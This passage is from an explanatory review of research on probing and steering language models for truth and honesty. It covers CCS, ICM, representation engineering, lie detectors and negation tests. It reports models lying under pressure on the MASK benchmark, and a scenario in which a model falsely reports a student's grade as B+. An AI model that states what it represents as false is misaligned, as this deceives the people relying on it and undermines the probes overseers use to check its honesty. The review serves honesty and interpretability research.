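The effect varied by dataset and model. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose the topic of a text, PCA and k-means still did well at the real task with Chinchilla, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the added word. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, was less affected, though some of its CCS probes also picked up the added word. Appending "Banana" is artificial, but real datasets can contain patterns that their users have not noticed, like the pleasant and unpleasant sentences that misled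 CCS on COPA.

### Alice's opinion

The second experiment used a more natural distractor. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews, whose answers everyone copies. It then gives a review, adds either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and asks for an opinion. All three methods predicted Alice's view accurately and the actual sentiment poorly. In Chinchilla, this happened at every layer the researchers probed. One mention of Alice's view was enough to produce the effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but it took several in T5-FLAN-XXL.

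Farquhar and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the probe might only detect whether the answer matches the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion, rather than read what Alice believes. That would be the same kind of combination as in the table above, and involves no representation of a person. The prompt also says that everyone copies Alice, so agreeing with her is a likely continuation of the text, and a probe could detect that too.

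In the third experiment, the prompt only implies Alice's opinion of the text the probe is tested on. Alice first chooses the topics of three short texts. She is right about a music album but wrong about two companies because, according to the prompt, she is an anti-capitalist who avoids the word "company". The probe then has to choose the topic of a fourth text, which was about a company in half of the cases. Almost half of the CCS probes answered the company texts as Alice would, and still did well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

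This is the paper's strongest evidence that CCS can recover a simulated character's view, but it is weak because it comes from one method on one model. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL were accurate despite the prompt, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in three other models. Even in Chinchilla, a probe could match Alice's answers without representing her, by combining "this answer is correct" with "this text is about a company".

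The fourth experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and added no distractor. It compared three prompts. The first only asked whether an answer was true or false. The second began with an instruction to interpret questions literally and not to fall for myths, and the third addressed that instruction to a "Professor Smith". In one model, the unsupervised methods, especially PCA and k-means, were more accurate with either instruction than without. In the other two models the differences were less systematic, and T5-11B's accuracy was mostly at chance.

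Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method for detecting what a model knows should not depend on instructions such as one to avoid myths. This claim is too strong, because CCS works only if the model evaluates each statement, and such an instruction may make it do so.

The choice of prompt is a problem all the same, because finding out which one works best takes labels.

### What the contrast pairs contribute

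CCS and PCA usually gave the same answers. Two methods that are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. In every case Farquhar and colleagues tested, CCS and PCA agreed more often than they would have if their errors were independent. This agreement alone is weak evidence, since both methods use the same activations and would tend to fail on the same hard questions.

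Scott Emmons had argued along the same lines earlier in 2023. He concluded that most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs, because the clustering variants that Burns and colleagues tested were nearly as accurate. He also suggested that the small remaining gap might come from the constant b, which CCS fits and the other variants fix at zero. Schouten and Bloem later rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, which a computer can solve directly without iterative training, and obtained similar accuracy.

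Roger's 20 perpendicular probes were all accurate, so they must mostly have given the same answers. The theorems and the "Banana" experiment concern a different kind of ambiguity, in which probes give different answers. This is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a model knows.

### Whether the candidates are few

Burns had anticipated part of this objection in 2022. He accepted that a model may have several truth-like features, such as one for what is true and one for what a human would say, but he expected only a few. He argued that a model would have little use for a feature tracking Bill Gates's opinion of a statement unless the prompt mentioned him. Researchers could therefore list the candidates and use further tests to identify the model's own view.

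Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list of consistent features would be short. Text on the internet comes from people with different politics, cultures and superstitions, and representing what each group believes helps a model predict that text. Adding more logical constraints would not do much to single out the model's own knowledge, because a character's beliefs can be coherent and satisfy them too.

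The experiments don't settle this. Alice appears in the prompt, so her influence is compatible with Burns's expectation. The DeepMind group also looked for cases where CCS finds the mistaken beliefs of a political group in a set of statements, but mostly got inaccurate and inconsistent probes. They still thought the hypothesis was probably correct and that Chinchilla might have been too weak to show it.

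Listing candidate directions can help when the distractor is simple. In COPA, the second-strongest direction was much better than the strongest at picking the right answer, but the researchers knew this only because they had labels.

Burns proposed a test to distinguish a feature for the model's own view from one for what a human would say. On questions too hard for any human, the human feature should give probabilities near 0.5, while the model's should give confident ones. The difficulties are that people are often confident and wrong, and that the confidence of current probes means little. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political value statements, which have no objectively correct answer, and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths. Equal confidence on both would give 50%. No unsupervised method reached 60%, even though some ranked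 the maths solutions well.

It is also unclear what a base model's own view would be. It is trained to predict text by many different writers, none of whom has to be the model itself. Farquhar and colleagues avoid the philosophical question by saying that something in the weights leads to consistently successful predictions, and that they want to access it.

### Removing distractors by clustering

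Laurito and colleagues try to remove distractors before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, has four steps:

1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair.
2. Group the pairs whose averages are similar, with a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Within each group, subtract the mean of the "Yes" inputs from each of them, do the same for the "No" inputs, and rescale both.
4. Train CCS or PCA on the result.

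In the example above, the average is (0, 1, 0) for a "Banana" pair and (0, −1, 0) for a "Shed" pair, so the pairs fall into two groups. All "positive" inputs in the "Banana" group have the activation (1, 1, 1), so subtracting their mean leaves only zeros. An additional entry for the correct sentiment would remain after this subtraction because it varies within the group. It would not affect the grouping because it has opposite signs in the two inputs of a pair and cancels out in the average.

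Cluster normalisation worked well against random words. In Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, it raised the average accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 and of PCA from 0.51 to 0.81. Logistic regression with labels reached 0.94. Cluster normalisation also did consistently better than the original procedure across six models and several layers.

It needs correct and incorrect answers to be balanced within each group, just as CCS needs them balanced across the whole dataset. Grouping the reviews by random word keeps this balance, but natural clusters may not.

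The method also cannot separate knowledge from a simulated person's beliefs, as Laurito and colleagues acknowledge. If a model represents what some person would think of each answer, that judgement, like correctness, usually reverses between the two inputs of a pair. It therefore cancels out in the average and remains after the average is subtracted. Canavan and colleagues ran some tests with cluster normalisation on their own datasets, and the results did not change their pessimistic conclusions.

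### From activations to labels

More recent work on unsupervised elicitation has largely moved away from the CCS loss. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method that Wen and colleagues compared with CCS, needs no activations. It searches for a set of true/false labels with a high score

U = αP − I

P measures how well the labels predict one another. For each example, the researchers prompt the model with all the other labelled examples and take the log probability it gives to that example's label. P is the sum of these log probabilities. The term I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem that are both labelled true. The number α, initially 50, sets the balance between P and I.

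The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. It may also keep a change that lowers U, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on, so that it doesn't get stuck early.

Llama 3 base models fine-tuned on the resulting labels scored within about one percentage point of models fine-tuned on correct labels, both on TruthfulQA and at checking maths solutions. Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

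Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability solves the problem Farquhar and colleagues raised, and it does solve part of it. An arbitrary labelling has zero loss in CCS, but it would score badly in ICM because the model could not predict one label from the others. The TruthfulQA result is also encouraging, since a method that followed popular opinion would do badly on that benchmark, although the benchmark may have been in Llama's training data, which they could not check. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately.

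But Alice's opinions can also be predicted from one another, and they can be consistent. U therefore does not favour the truth over a coherent point of view that the model can easily recognise. A related limit is that ICM can only find concepts that are already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model did not already associate the sun with quality.

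Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when something else is more salient. Instead of ICM, they used a method of similar accuracy that needs less compute and repeatedly relabels examples using the model's previous labels as a prompt. They also tested CCS, PCA and several other probes. When they added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. The losses were mostly under 5 points with extra punctuation and under 2 with a change of tense.

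Farquhar et al. also used LIAR, a set of political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, the predictions of every method except ensembles of PCA probes matched political leaning better than factual correctness. The relabelling method did better on a set of online comments, where it was the only method whose predictions clearly matched sexual explicitness, which the prompt asked about, rather than toxicity.

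*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theoretical explanation of why such methods can work. It treats ICM, relabelling and debate between models as ways to make a model's answers jointly as probable as possible according to the pretrained model. If more probable answers get shorter descriptions, this amounts to choosing the answers with the shortest description. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available guide to which answers should count as simple. On that account, the chosen answers are true if the true answers are the simplest ones under the pretrained model. But a widespread human error may well be simpler than the truth under a model trained on human writing, and Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could go unnoticed on tasks for which people lack reliable labels.

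## Zou et al. 2023: reading and changing honesty

CCS looks for a logical pattern that truth shares with many other properties. Zou and colleagues (2023) took a more direct approach by naming the property they wanted, such as truthfulness, in the prompt. They expected the activations to vary mainly along a direction for that property. They call the wider programme representation engineering and divide it into reading, which means finding such a direction and scoring activations along it, and control, which means steering. Most of their honesty experiments used Meta's 2023 Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters, all far weaker than current models.

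### Linear artificial tomography

The reading method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), is modelled on brain imaging and has three steps:

1. Choose some texts, the stimuli, and insert each into a template that should make the model process the property.
2. Run the model on every text and record the activation at a chosen layer and token.
3. Arrange the activations in pairs, subtract one from the other, scale each difference to length 1, and compute the first principal component of the differences. This is the reading vector.

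The score of a new text is the dot product of its activation with the reading vector. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough.

Zou and colleagues distinguish concepts from functions. A concept is a property of the text that the model reads, such as whether an answer is true. The template for truth starts with "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", gives a question and an answer, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". They take the activation at the last token, just before the model would state the amount. Any two of these prompts can form a pair. If half of the answers are true, about half of the random pairs combine a true answer with a false one, and the difference between the two activations in such a pair should point along the truth direction or opposite to it.

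A function is something the model does while it writes, such as being honest. For honesty, the instruction is "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", or the same sentence with "a dishonest person", and a statement follows as the model's reply. Each contrast pair consists of the activations at the same token of the same statement, once after each instruction.

For functions, Zou and colleagues also reverse the sign of every second difference. An invented example with two entries shows why. The first entry depends on the instruction and the second on something unrelated.

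| Statement | Honest minus dishonest | With alternating signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) |
| 3 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| 4 | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) |

Principal component analysis measures variation around the mean. Without alternating signs, the first entry is always 2, so the first principal component is (0, 1), which is unrelated to the instruction. With alternating signs, the first entry varies most, and the first principal component is (1, 0).

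LAT's accuracy depends heavily on the template. When Zou and colleagues applied LAT to descriptions of more and less pleasant situations, accuracy was much lower without a template than with one that asked about the happiness in each. Templates may also help explain why LAT did better than CCS on DeBERTa, where LAT averaged 82% over six datasets and CCS averaged 69%. The gap was largest on COPA, at 90% against 61%, where the template asked the model to consider how plausible the reasoning was. The contrast between pleasant and unpleasant sentences can mislead CCS on this dataset, and asking about plausibility may keep that contrast from dominating.

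### Where labels enter

Zou and colleagues describe their procedure as unsupervised, and computing the reading vector for a concept does not require labels. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and each layer has its own reading vector, so they used labelled examples to decide which end of the direction means "true" and which layer to read.

Zou et al. needed few examples for their tests on TruthfulQA. One version used 25 school science questions, another used five question-and-answer examples written by Llama 2 13B, and a third used six sample questions with added false answers. The choice of layer can make a large difference. In the 13B model, the third version scored 54.2% at the layer chosen with these examples and 64.2% at the layer that turned out to be best.

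For functions, the instructions act as labels. The researcher knows which activations followed the "honest" instruction and which followed the "dishonest" one, so finding the honesty direction is closer to supervised training than to CCS.

Small stimulus sets also make the method less stable. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of runs did much worse than average because the random sample varied in some superficial feature, which the first principal component captured instead.

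### Three scores on TruthfulQA

The best-known results come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 categories (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022). In the multiple-choice version that Zou and colleagues used, each question has one correct answer and usually four or five incorrect ones, so guessing would succeed about one time in five.

Standard scoring picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Another method prompts the model to rate an answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Zou and colleagues gave the steps values from −1 to 1 and averaged them, weighted by the probability of each step. LAT scores each answer with the reading vector. The three LAT figures for each model come from three different sets of stimuli, none of which used the test questions.

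| Model | Standard scoring | Verbal rating | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0%, 58.9%, 58.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6%, 53.1%, 54.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9%, 69.8%, 69.8% |
| Mean | 32.3% | 47.2% | 56.8%, 60.6%, 60.7% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth, and that the low standard scores are largely due to dishonesty, meaning that the models knowingly give answers that deviate from this concept. They add that larger models may be less honest, since the verbal ratings improve with size and the standard scores do not.

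### Whether the gap means dishonesty

The results are good evidence that the activations contain information about which answers are true. They are much weaker evidence that the model is dishonest, because the probe and the standard score differ in other ways besides their access to activations.

One difference is that standard scoring adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which penalises long answers. If every token had a probability of 0.5, a six-token answer would have a probability of 1/64 and an eight-token answer 1/256. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, a 2026 audit of truthfulness benchmarks, the true answers in TruthfulQA are slightly longer and more hedged than the false ones. The model in this test also assigns probabilities to sentences that someone else wrote, rather than asserting anything itself, and a common misconception may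 be a probable sentence.

Changing the question to ask for a verbal rating raised the 70B model's accuracy by 29 points without any access to activations, and LAT added only another 7 to 11. A model that rates the false answer as untruthful when asked is not concealing much. The 7B model's ratings were barely better than its standard score, while LAT gained at least 23 points over them, so its activations held information that neither its ratings nor its standard answers expressed. But a small model may be bad at using a seven-step scale. That would be a failure of readout, the computation by which a model turns what it represents into an answer, and would not require the model to assert something it represents as false.

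The LAT score may also be closer to an output than it seems. Its template stops where the model would state how truthful the answer is, so the last activation probably contains the rating that the model is about to give. Zou and colleagues tested the effect of adding a remark in which the user suggests a random rating. LAT accuracy at the last token fell from 53.9% to 37.9% in the 7B model, from 49.7% to 37.8% in the 13B model and from 64.3% to 58.1% in the 70B model. In the two smaller models, it fell by more points than the accuracy of the verbal rating did. When they instead read the activation at "truth", the first token of "truthfulness" in the template, the losses were 2.8, 0.6 and 6.4 points. A probe for what the model represents as true should not follow the user's guess, but how much LAT does so can depend on which token is read.

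Wording is another possibility. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on six superficial features, such as the number of negations and the length of an answer. Without access to the questions, it distinguished true from false answers in the newer two-choice version of TruthfulQA with 68.9% accuracy. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, estimated that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the older multiple-choice version with the question hidden.

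This explanation is less convincing for the LAT results. The reading vectors came from other data, so they could not have been fitted to the peculiarities of TruthfulQA and would benefit only if they tracked cautious wording in general. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) explain in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that a model can often find the true answer by choosing the odd one out. This requires seeing all the options at once, so it does not apply to LAT, which scores each answer separately.

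A better test of dishonesty would establish what the model represents as true independently of the answer under test. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), including several members of the 2023 team, apply this idea in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms, then give it a task that pressures it to say something false, such as writing a press statement. They count the statement as a lie only if it contradicts the answer the model gave consistently without pressure.

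By this standard, ten well-known models from early 2025 did lie, at rates from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Ren and colleagues also argue that truthfulness benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, which makes the 2023 interpretation of the TruthfulQA gap hard to defend. But the broader claim that models sometimes say what they do not "believe" has held up.

### The honesty direction and the lie detector

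To find a direction for honesty, Zou and colleagues used true statements as the replies to the two "Pretend you're" instructions. The resulting reading vector classified held-out examples by instruction with over 90% accuracy.

This figure says little about lying. The replies were the same true statements in both conditions, so the model was not lying even after the instruction to be dishonest. The probe identified which instruction stood earlier in the prompt, and a program that searched the text for the word "dishonest" would do so perfectly. A direction that tracks an instruction might also track lies that no one has asked for, but only tests on such lies can show it. (Later researchers trained a deception probe on the same kind of instructions and tested it more thoroughly.)

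Zou and colleagues tried the direction on a few scenarios in which the model had an incentive to lie rather than an instruction to. In one, the model admits to having copied a friend's homework. In another, it has killed someone and tells the police that it acted in self-defence. The scores indicated more dishonesty in the second. But a killing differs from copied homework in many ways besides the lie, so two examples cannot show that the lie caused the difference in scores.

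They also built a detector that gives every token a dishonesty score by summing the negated honesty scores from the 20 middle layers. The main demonstration involves a student who got a D− and has destroyed the teacher's gradebook. When asked what grade the student would report, the model says D−. When the prompt adds that the student must avoid a bad grade, the model says B+ and the dishonesty scores are higher.

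The detector also reacted in the honest answer, at words about the temptation to claim a better grade. Zou and colleagues note that it picks up thoughts about lying as well as lies. They also note that the model gave the letters A, B and C a combined probability of 60% when it wrote "D", which they take as a sign of a potential for dishonesty. Both observations fit equally well with a direction that tracks the topic of dishonesty. A similar detector for immorality responded to the phrase "use the gun" in harmless text. The scenarios illustrate how a lie detector could work, but without a count of hits and false alarms on many labelled examples, they don't show how well this one does.

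### Four kinds of evidence

Zou and colleagues were aware that a high reading score is limited evidence, and set out four kinds of experiment for testing a direction.

| Evidence | Experiment | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predict the property from the activation | The direction carries information about the property |
| Manipulation | Strengthen or weaken the direction and observe the output | The direction influences behaviour |
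| Termination | Remove the direction and measure the loss in performance | The direction is necessary |
| Recovery | Remove the property entirely, then restore only this direction | The direction is sufficient |

They applied the first three to utility, meaning how pleasant a situation is for the person in it. They used Llama 2 13B chat and pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. They compared directions from several methods, including principal component analysis, logistic regression and the difference between class means. For correlation, they tested whether each direction identified the more pleasant scenario in a pair. For manipulation, they cut 250 scenarios off midway and had the model complete each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A separate sentiment classifier checked whether the completion with the direction added was more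 positive. For termination, they removed the direction and measured how far accuracy fell.

Logistic regression classified best, but steering along its direction had little or no effect. The difference between the activations for the words "Love" and "Hate" classified and steered well, but removing it hardly lowered accuracy. The difference of class means did best across the three tests of classification, steering and removal, and principal component analysis also had a clear effect in each.

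How logistic regression works can explain part of this. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for pleasant scenarios and −1 for unpleasant ones, plus random noise, and the second entry is the same noise alone. The direction (1, −1) cancels the noise and classifies perfectly, but adding it to an activation also changes the second entry, which has nothing to do with pleasantness. If the noise averages zero in both classes, the difference of means is (2, 0), and adding that changes only the first entry.

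For honesty, Zou and colleagues report correlation and manipulation experiments, but no termination or recovery experiments. Their evidence therefore does not show that the honesty direction is necessary or sufficient for the model to answer honestly.

### Steering on TruthfulQA

Unlike a reading vector, which is the same for every input, a contrast vector is computed separately for each input. The researcher runs the model on the same text with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and again with "Give an untruthful answer", subtracts the second activation from the first, and adds a multiple of the difference to the activation in the actual run. Zou and colleagues did this at every third layer over most of the network, starting with the earliest and recomputing the vector each time, because a change at one layer alters all the later ones. This takes more than three times the usual computation.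 To avoid the extra computation, they also trained small additions to the model's weights to imitate the effect, a method they call LoRRA.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |

All figures use standard scoring. The rise from 35.9% to 54.0% is large, and Zou and colleagues report that telling the model to be more truthful did not improve the standard score. Changing the model's activations can therefore shift its probabilities towards true answers.

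But these experiments do not test the direction that scored 57% to 61% as a probe. That direction came from asking how truthful an answer is, while the steering vectors came from instructions to answer truthfully or untruthfully. Steering with a fixed reading vector also gave only modest gains of 3.1 and 6.5 points. Most of the improvement required contrast vectors, which are computed separately for each input and are not probe directions.

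Ren and colleagues later tested LoRRA on MASK with the same two Llama 2 models. LoRRA raised the share of cases without a lie by 6.6 points in the 7B model and 13.1 in the 13B model. A short system prompt asking for honest and truthful answers raised it more in the 7B model, by 12.2 points, but less in the 13B model, by 8.8. Neither method came close to eliminating lies. Evasive replies do not count as lies on this measure, so some of the gain from either method could come from evasion.

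### Later tests of reading and steering

The mismatch between classifying and steering also appears in newer models and for many more properties. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared methods on two Google chat models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts for each of four model layers. The concepts were mostly topics and features of wording, e.g. the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model rated each steered reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. A low rating on any of these sharply lowered the overall score.

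| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |

The probe and the difference of means were equally good at detection, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well, as in the utility experiment. Prompting steered far better than either. LAT did poorly at both tasks, but Wu and colleagues paired activations from ordinary text at random, without a template that names the concept. Their result suggests that the first principal component is a poor guide to a concept that nothing in the prompt makes prominent. They did not test LAT with its usual template, and their benchmark did not focus on honesty. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 at detection, so most of these concepts were much easier to recognise from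 the text than a lie would be.

In their 2026 review, Barez and colleagues still describe steering as a causal test for probes, but adding a direction can also change behaviour the wrong way. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) computed difference-of-means directions for five properties, including truthfulness, in the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention module) of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Olmo 3 models. For every model and property, they found heads where the direction classified well but adding it made the model show less of the property. In one Qwen head, the direction for a preference for wealth had an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of that direction steadily reduced the preference.

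They had searched for such heads, so this finding alone does not show how common they are. But a standard method selects the heads that classify best and steers them all in the direction that classification suggests. Torop and colleagues used the effect on later heads to identify those that appeared to be inverted. Reversing the steering direction for these heads improved results in 27 of 30 experiments. One exception was promoting truthfulness in Qwen, where the standard method scored 0.91 and the reversals scored 0.86. So even when labels identify which end of a direction goes with true statements, they may not show which way to steer.

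Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) ran the closest later test of honesty itself in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*. They computed the first principal component of differences between honest and dishonest prompts, much as in LAT, and used it to steer seven models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families on MASK. Adding the direction at a single layer lowered the honesty score of Qwen 2.5 7B from 27.0 to 24.4 and of Qwen 2.5 14B from 23.4 to 20.9. Spreading the steering over many layers, strongest in the middle, raised their scores to 33.9 and 30.1, and raised that of Llama 3.1 8B from 20.8 to 38.0. Spreading was better than both no steering and single-layer steering in six of the seven models. The exception was Mistral 7B, which scored 40.7 with a single layer and 32.9 with many.

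This is better evidence than the TruthfulQA results that an honesty direction can affect whether a model contradicts itself under pressure. The size of the effect is less certain, because the reported averages include the quarter of the benchmark on which Góral and colleagues tuned the steering layers and strengths. They also did not compare steering with a plain instruction to be honest, which had worked about as well as LoRRA on Llama 2.

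## True and false statements: the test of negation

Zou and colleagues found their directions with prompts that mentioned truthfulness or honesty. A simpler approach is to give a model plain statements, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", and train a probe to predict from the activations whether each statement is true. These probes can do well on topics they were not trained on, but early ones failed when the statements contained the word "not". Negation is a good test because it reverses a statement's truth while changing hardly any of its words.

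### A classifier for six topics

Azaria and Mitchell argue in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) that a model needs to represent whether a sentence is true in order to predict what follows it. For example, a text that says the sun orbits the Earth will often go on to call this a misconception. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues reproduced this effect in a one-layer toy model. In its training data, true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The model quickly memorised individual facts and more slowly learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which improved its predictions.

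Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general scientific facts. For the first five topics, they took true statements from tables and made false ones by inserting a value from another row, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. Their classifier, SAPLMA, is a small nonlinear network with three hidden layers. It takes the activation at the end of a statement and outputs the probability that the statement is true. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

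| Method | Cities | Elements | Average of six topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA on Llama 2 7B | 92% | 69% | 83% |
| SAPLMA on OPT-6.7b | 81% | 62% | 71% |
| Asking OPT-6.7b, with three examples | 54% | 57% | 54% |
| Same classifier on BERT, an older model | 54% | 56% | 54% |

The averages for SAPLMA are somewhat inflated, because they come from whichever of five layers scored best on the test topics. At the last layer they were 71% and 64%. But the BERT result suggests that the wording of the statements alone gave little indication of whether they were true.

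The classifier was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, reaching 64% at the best layer. It rated about 70% of them as true, when only 49% were. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that it may have accepted any sentence that seemed plausible. They also list scores for some individual sentences, including two with a negation, "Humans don't need water" (0.03) and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" (0.08). Both are false, so a classifier that gave every negated sentence a low score would also have been right about them.

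### Adding the word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta, and tested it on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
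| Facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, with more training data | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Negated companies | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Negated companies, with more training data | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

An accuracy of 37% means that the classifier relied on a feature that correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones. The activations still contain information about truth, since reversing every prediction would give 63%. If the classifier had ignored "not" completely, it would have been wrong about every negated fact whose original it got right, and its accuracy would have been about 18%.

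The rows with more training data are stronger evidence against the classifier. Before it was tested on the negated facts, it had trained on the original facts with their labels and on 550 negated statements about companies, yet it was right only 53% to 60% of the time.

Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS on pairs made of a statement and its negation. The loss was low, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had mostly learned to detect "not". Subtracting the mean of each set prevents this only for a linear probe, and this one had a hidden layer of 100 units.

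### What would make it a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better data would not fully solve the problem. Among statements that people can label, truth coincides with many other properties, such as "true and contains no negation", "true and easily verified online" or "true and commonly believed". Adding negated statements to the training data rules out the first, but they argue that no set of statements that people can label reliably would rule out all of them.

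Unsupervised methods have a similar problem, because "true and commonly believed" is as consistent a feature as "true". Farquhar and colleagues later extended this point to every yes-or-no feature.

Even a probe that always gives the right answer might not reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite of what he says. The forecasts depend entirely on information from the uncle, but he believes the opposite and buys shares accordingly.

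To exclude such cases, they adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The last condition creates a problem for probes trained on correct labels. If a model wrongly represents Sydney as the capital of Australia, a probe for its beliefs should classify "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, but training penalises the probe for doing so.

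Some critics hold that language models cannot have beliefs because they only predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann consider it an empirical question whether a model tracks truth in order to predict text.

A year later, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four criteria, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

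- Accuracy: it matches the truth on statements that the model can be expected to know about.
- Coherence: it respects logic, so a statement and its negation do not both count as true.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different topics.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing output.

By these standards, SAPLMA was fairly accurate and fairly uniform across topics, but it did badly on coherence. Its developers had not tested use.

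### Curated statements and the mass-mean probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran experiments relevant to all four criteria on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built datasets of simple statements that the models were very likely to understand, using templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and "[number] is larger than [number]". Other datasets contain negations of these statements, or pairs of them joined with "and" or "or".

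The negated statements also help to separate truth from plausibility. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. The correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was 0.85 for the affirmative city statements and −0.63 for the negated ones. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings of nonfactual text. These probes did well on some true/false datasets where truth and probability are positively correlated, but worse than chance on others where the correlation is negative. The models therefore represent something about truth beyond how plausible a text is.

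Their mass-mean probe uses the difference of class means:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(x) = σ(θ · x)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean activations of the true and the false statements, and σ is the function that logistic regression uses to turn a score into a probability. They first subtract the overall mean from the activations, so no constant b is needed. For new examples from the dataset on which they trained the probe, they use a corrected version:

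p(x) = σ(θ · Σ⁻¹x)

The matrix Σ describes how the entries of the activations vary together within each class. In the earlier example where two entries shared the same noise, the correction turns θ = (2, 0) into approximately a multiple of (1, −1), which classifies better. The uncorrected θ can still be used for steering.

Probes transferred better when the training data contained statements together with their opposites. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements comparing numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. The two datasets have almost nothing in common except that their statements are true or false, so this is stronger evidence of uniformity than transfer from cities to companies. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, while in the 70B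 model they separated along the same direction for both.

To test use, Marks and Tegmark showed the model two labelled statements about Spanish words, then a third followed by "This statement is:". They measured the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", averaged over many statements. Then they added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of each false statement and measured again. The normalised indirect effect is

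effect = (D* − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻)

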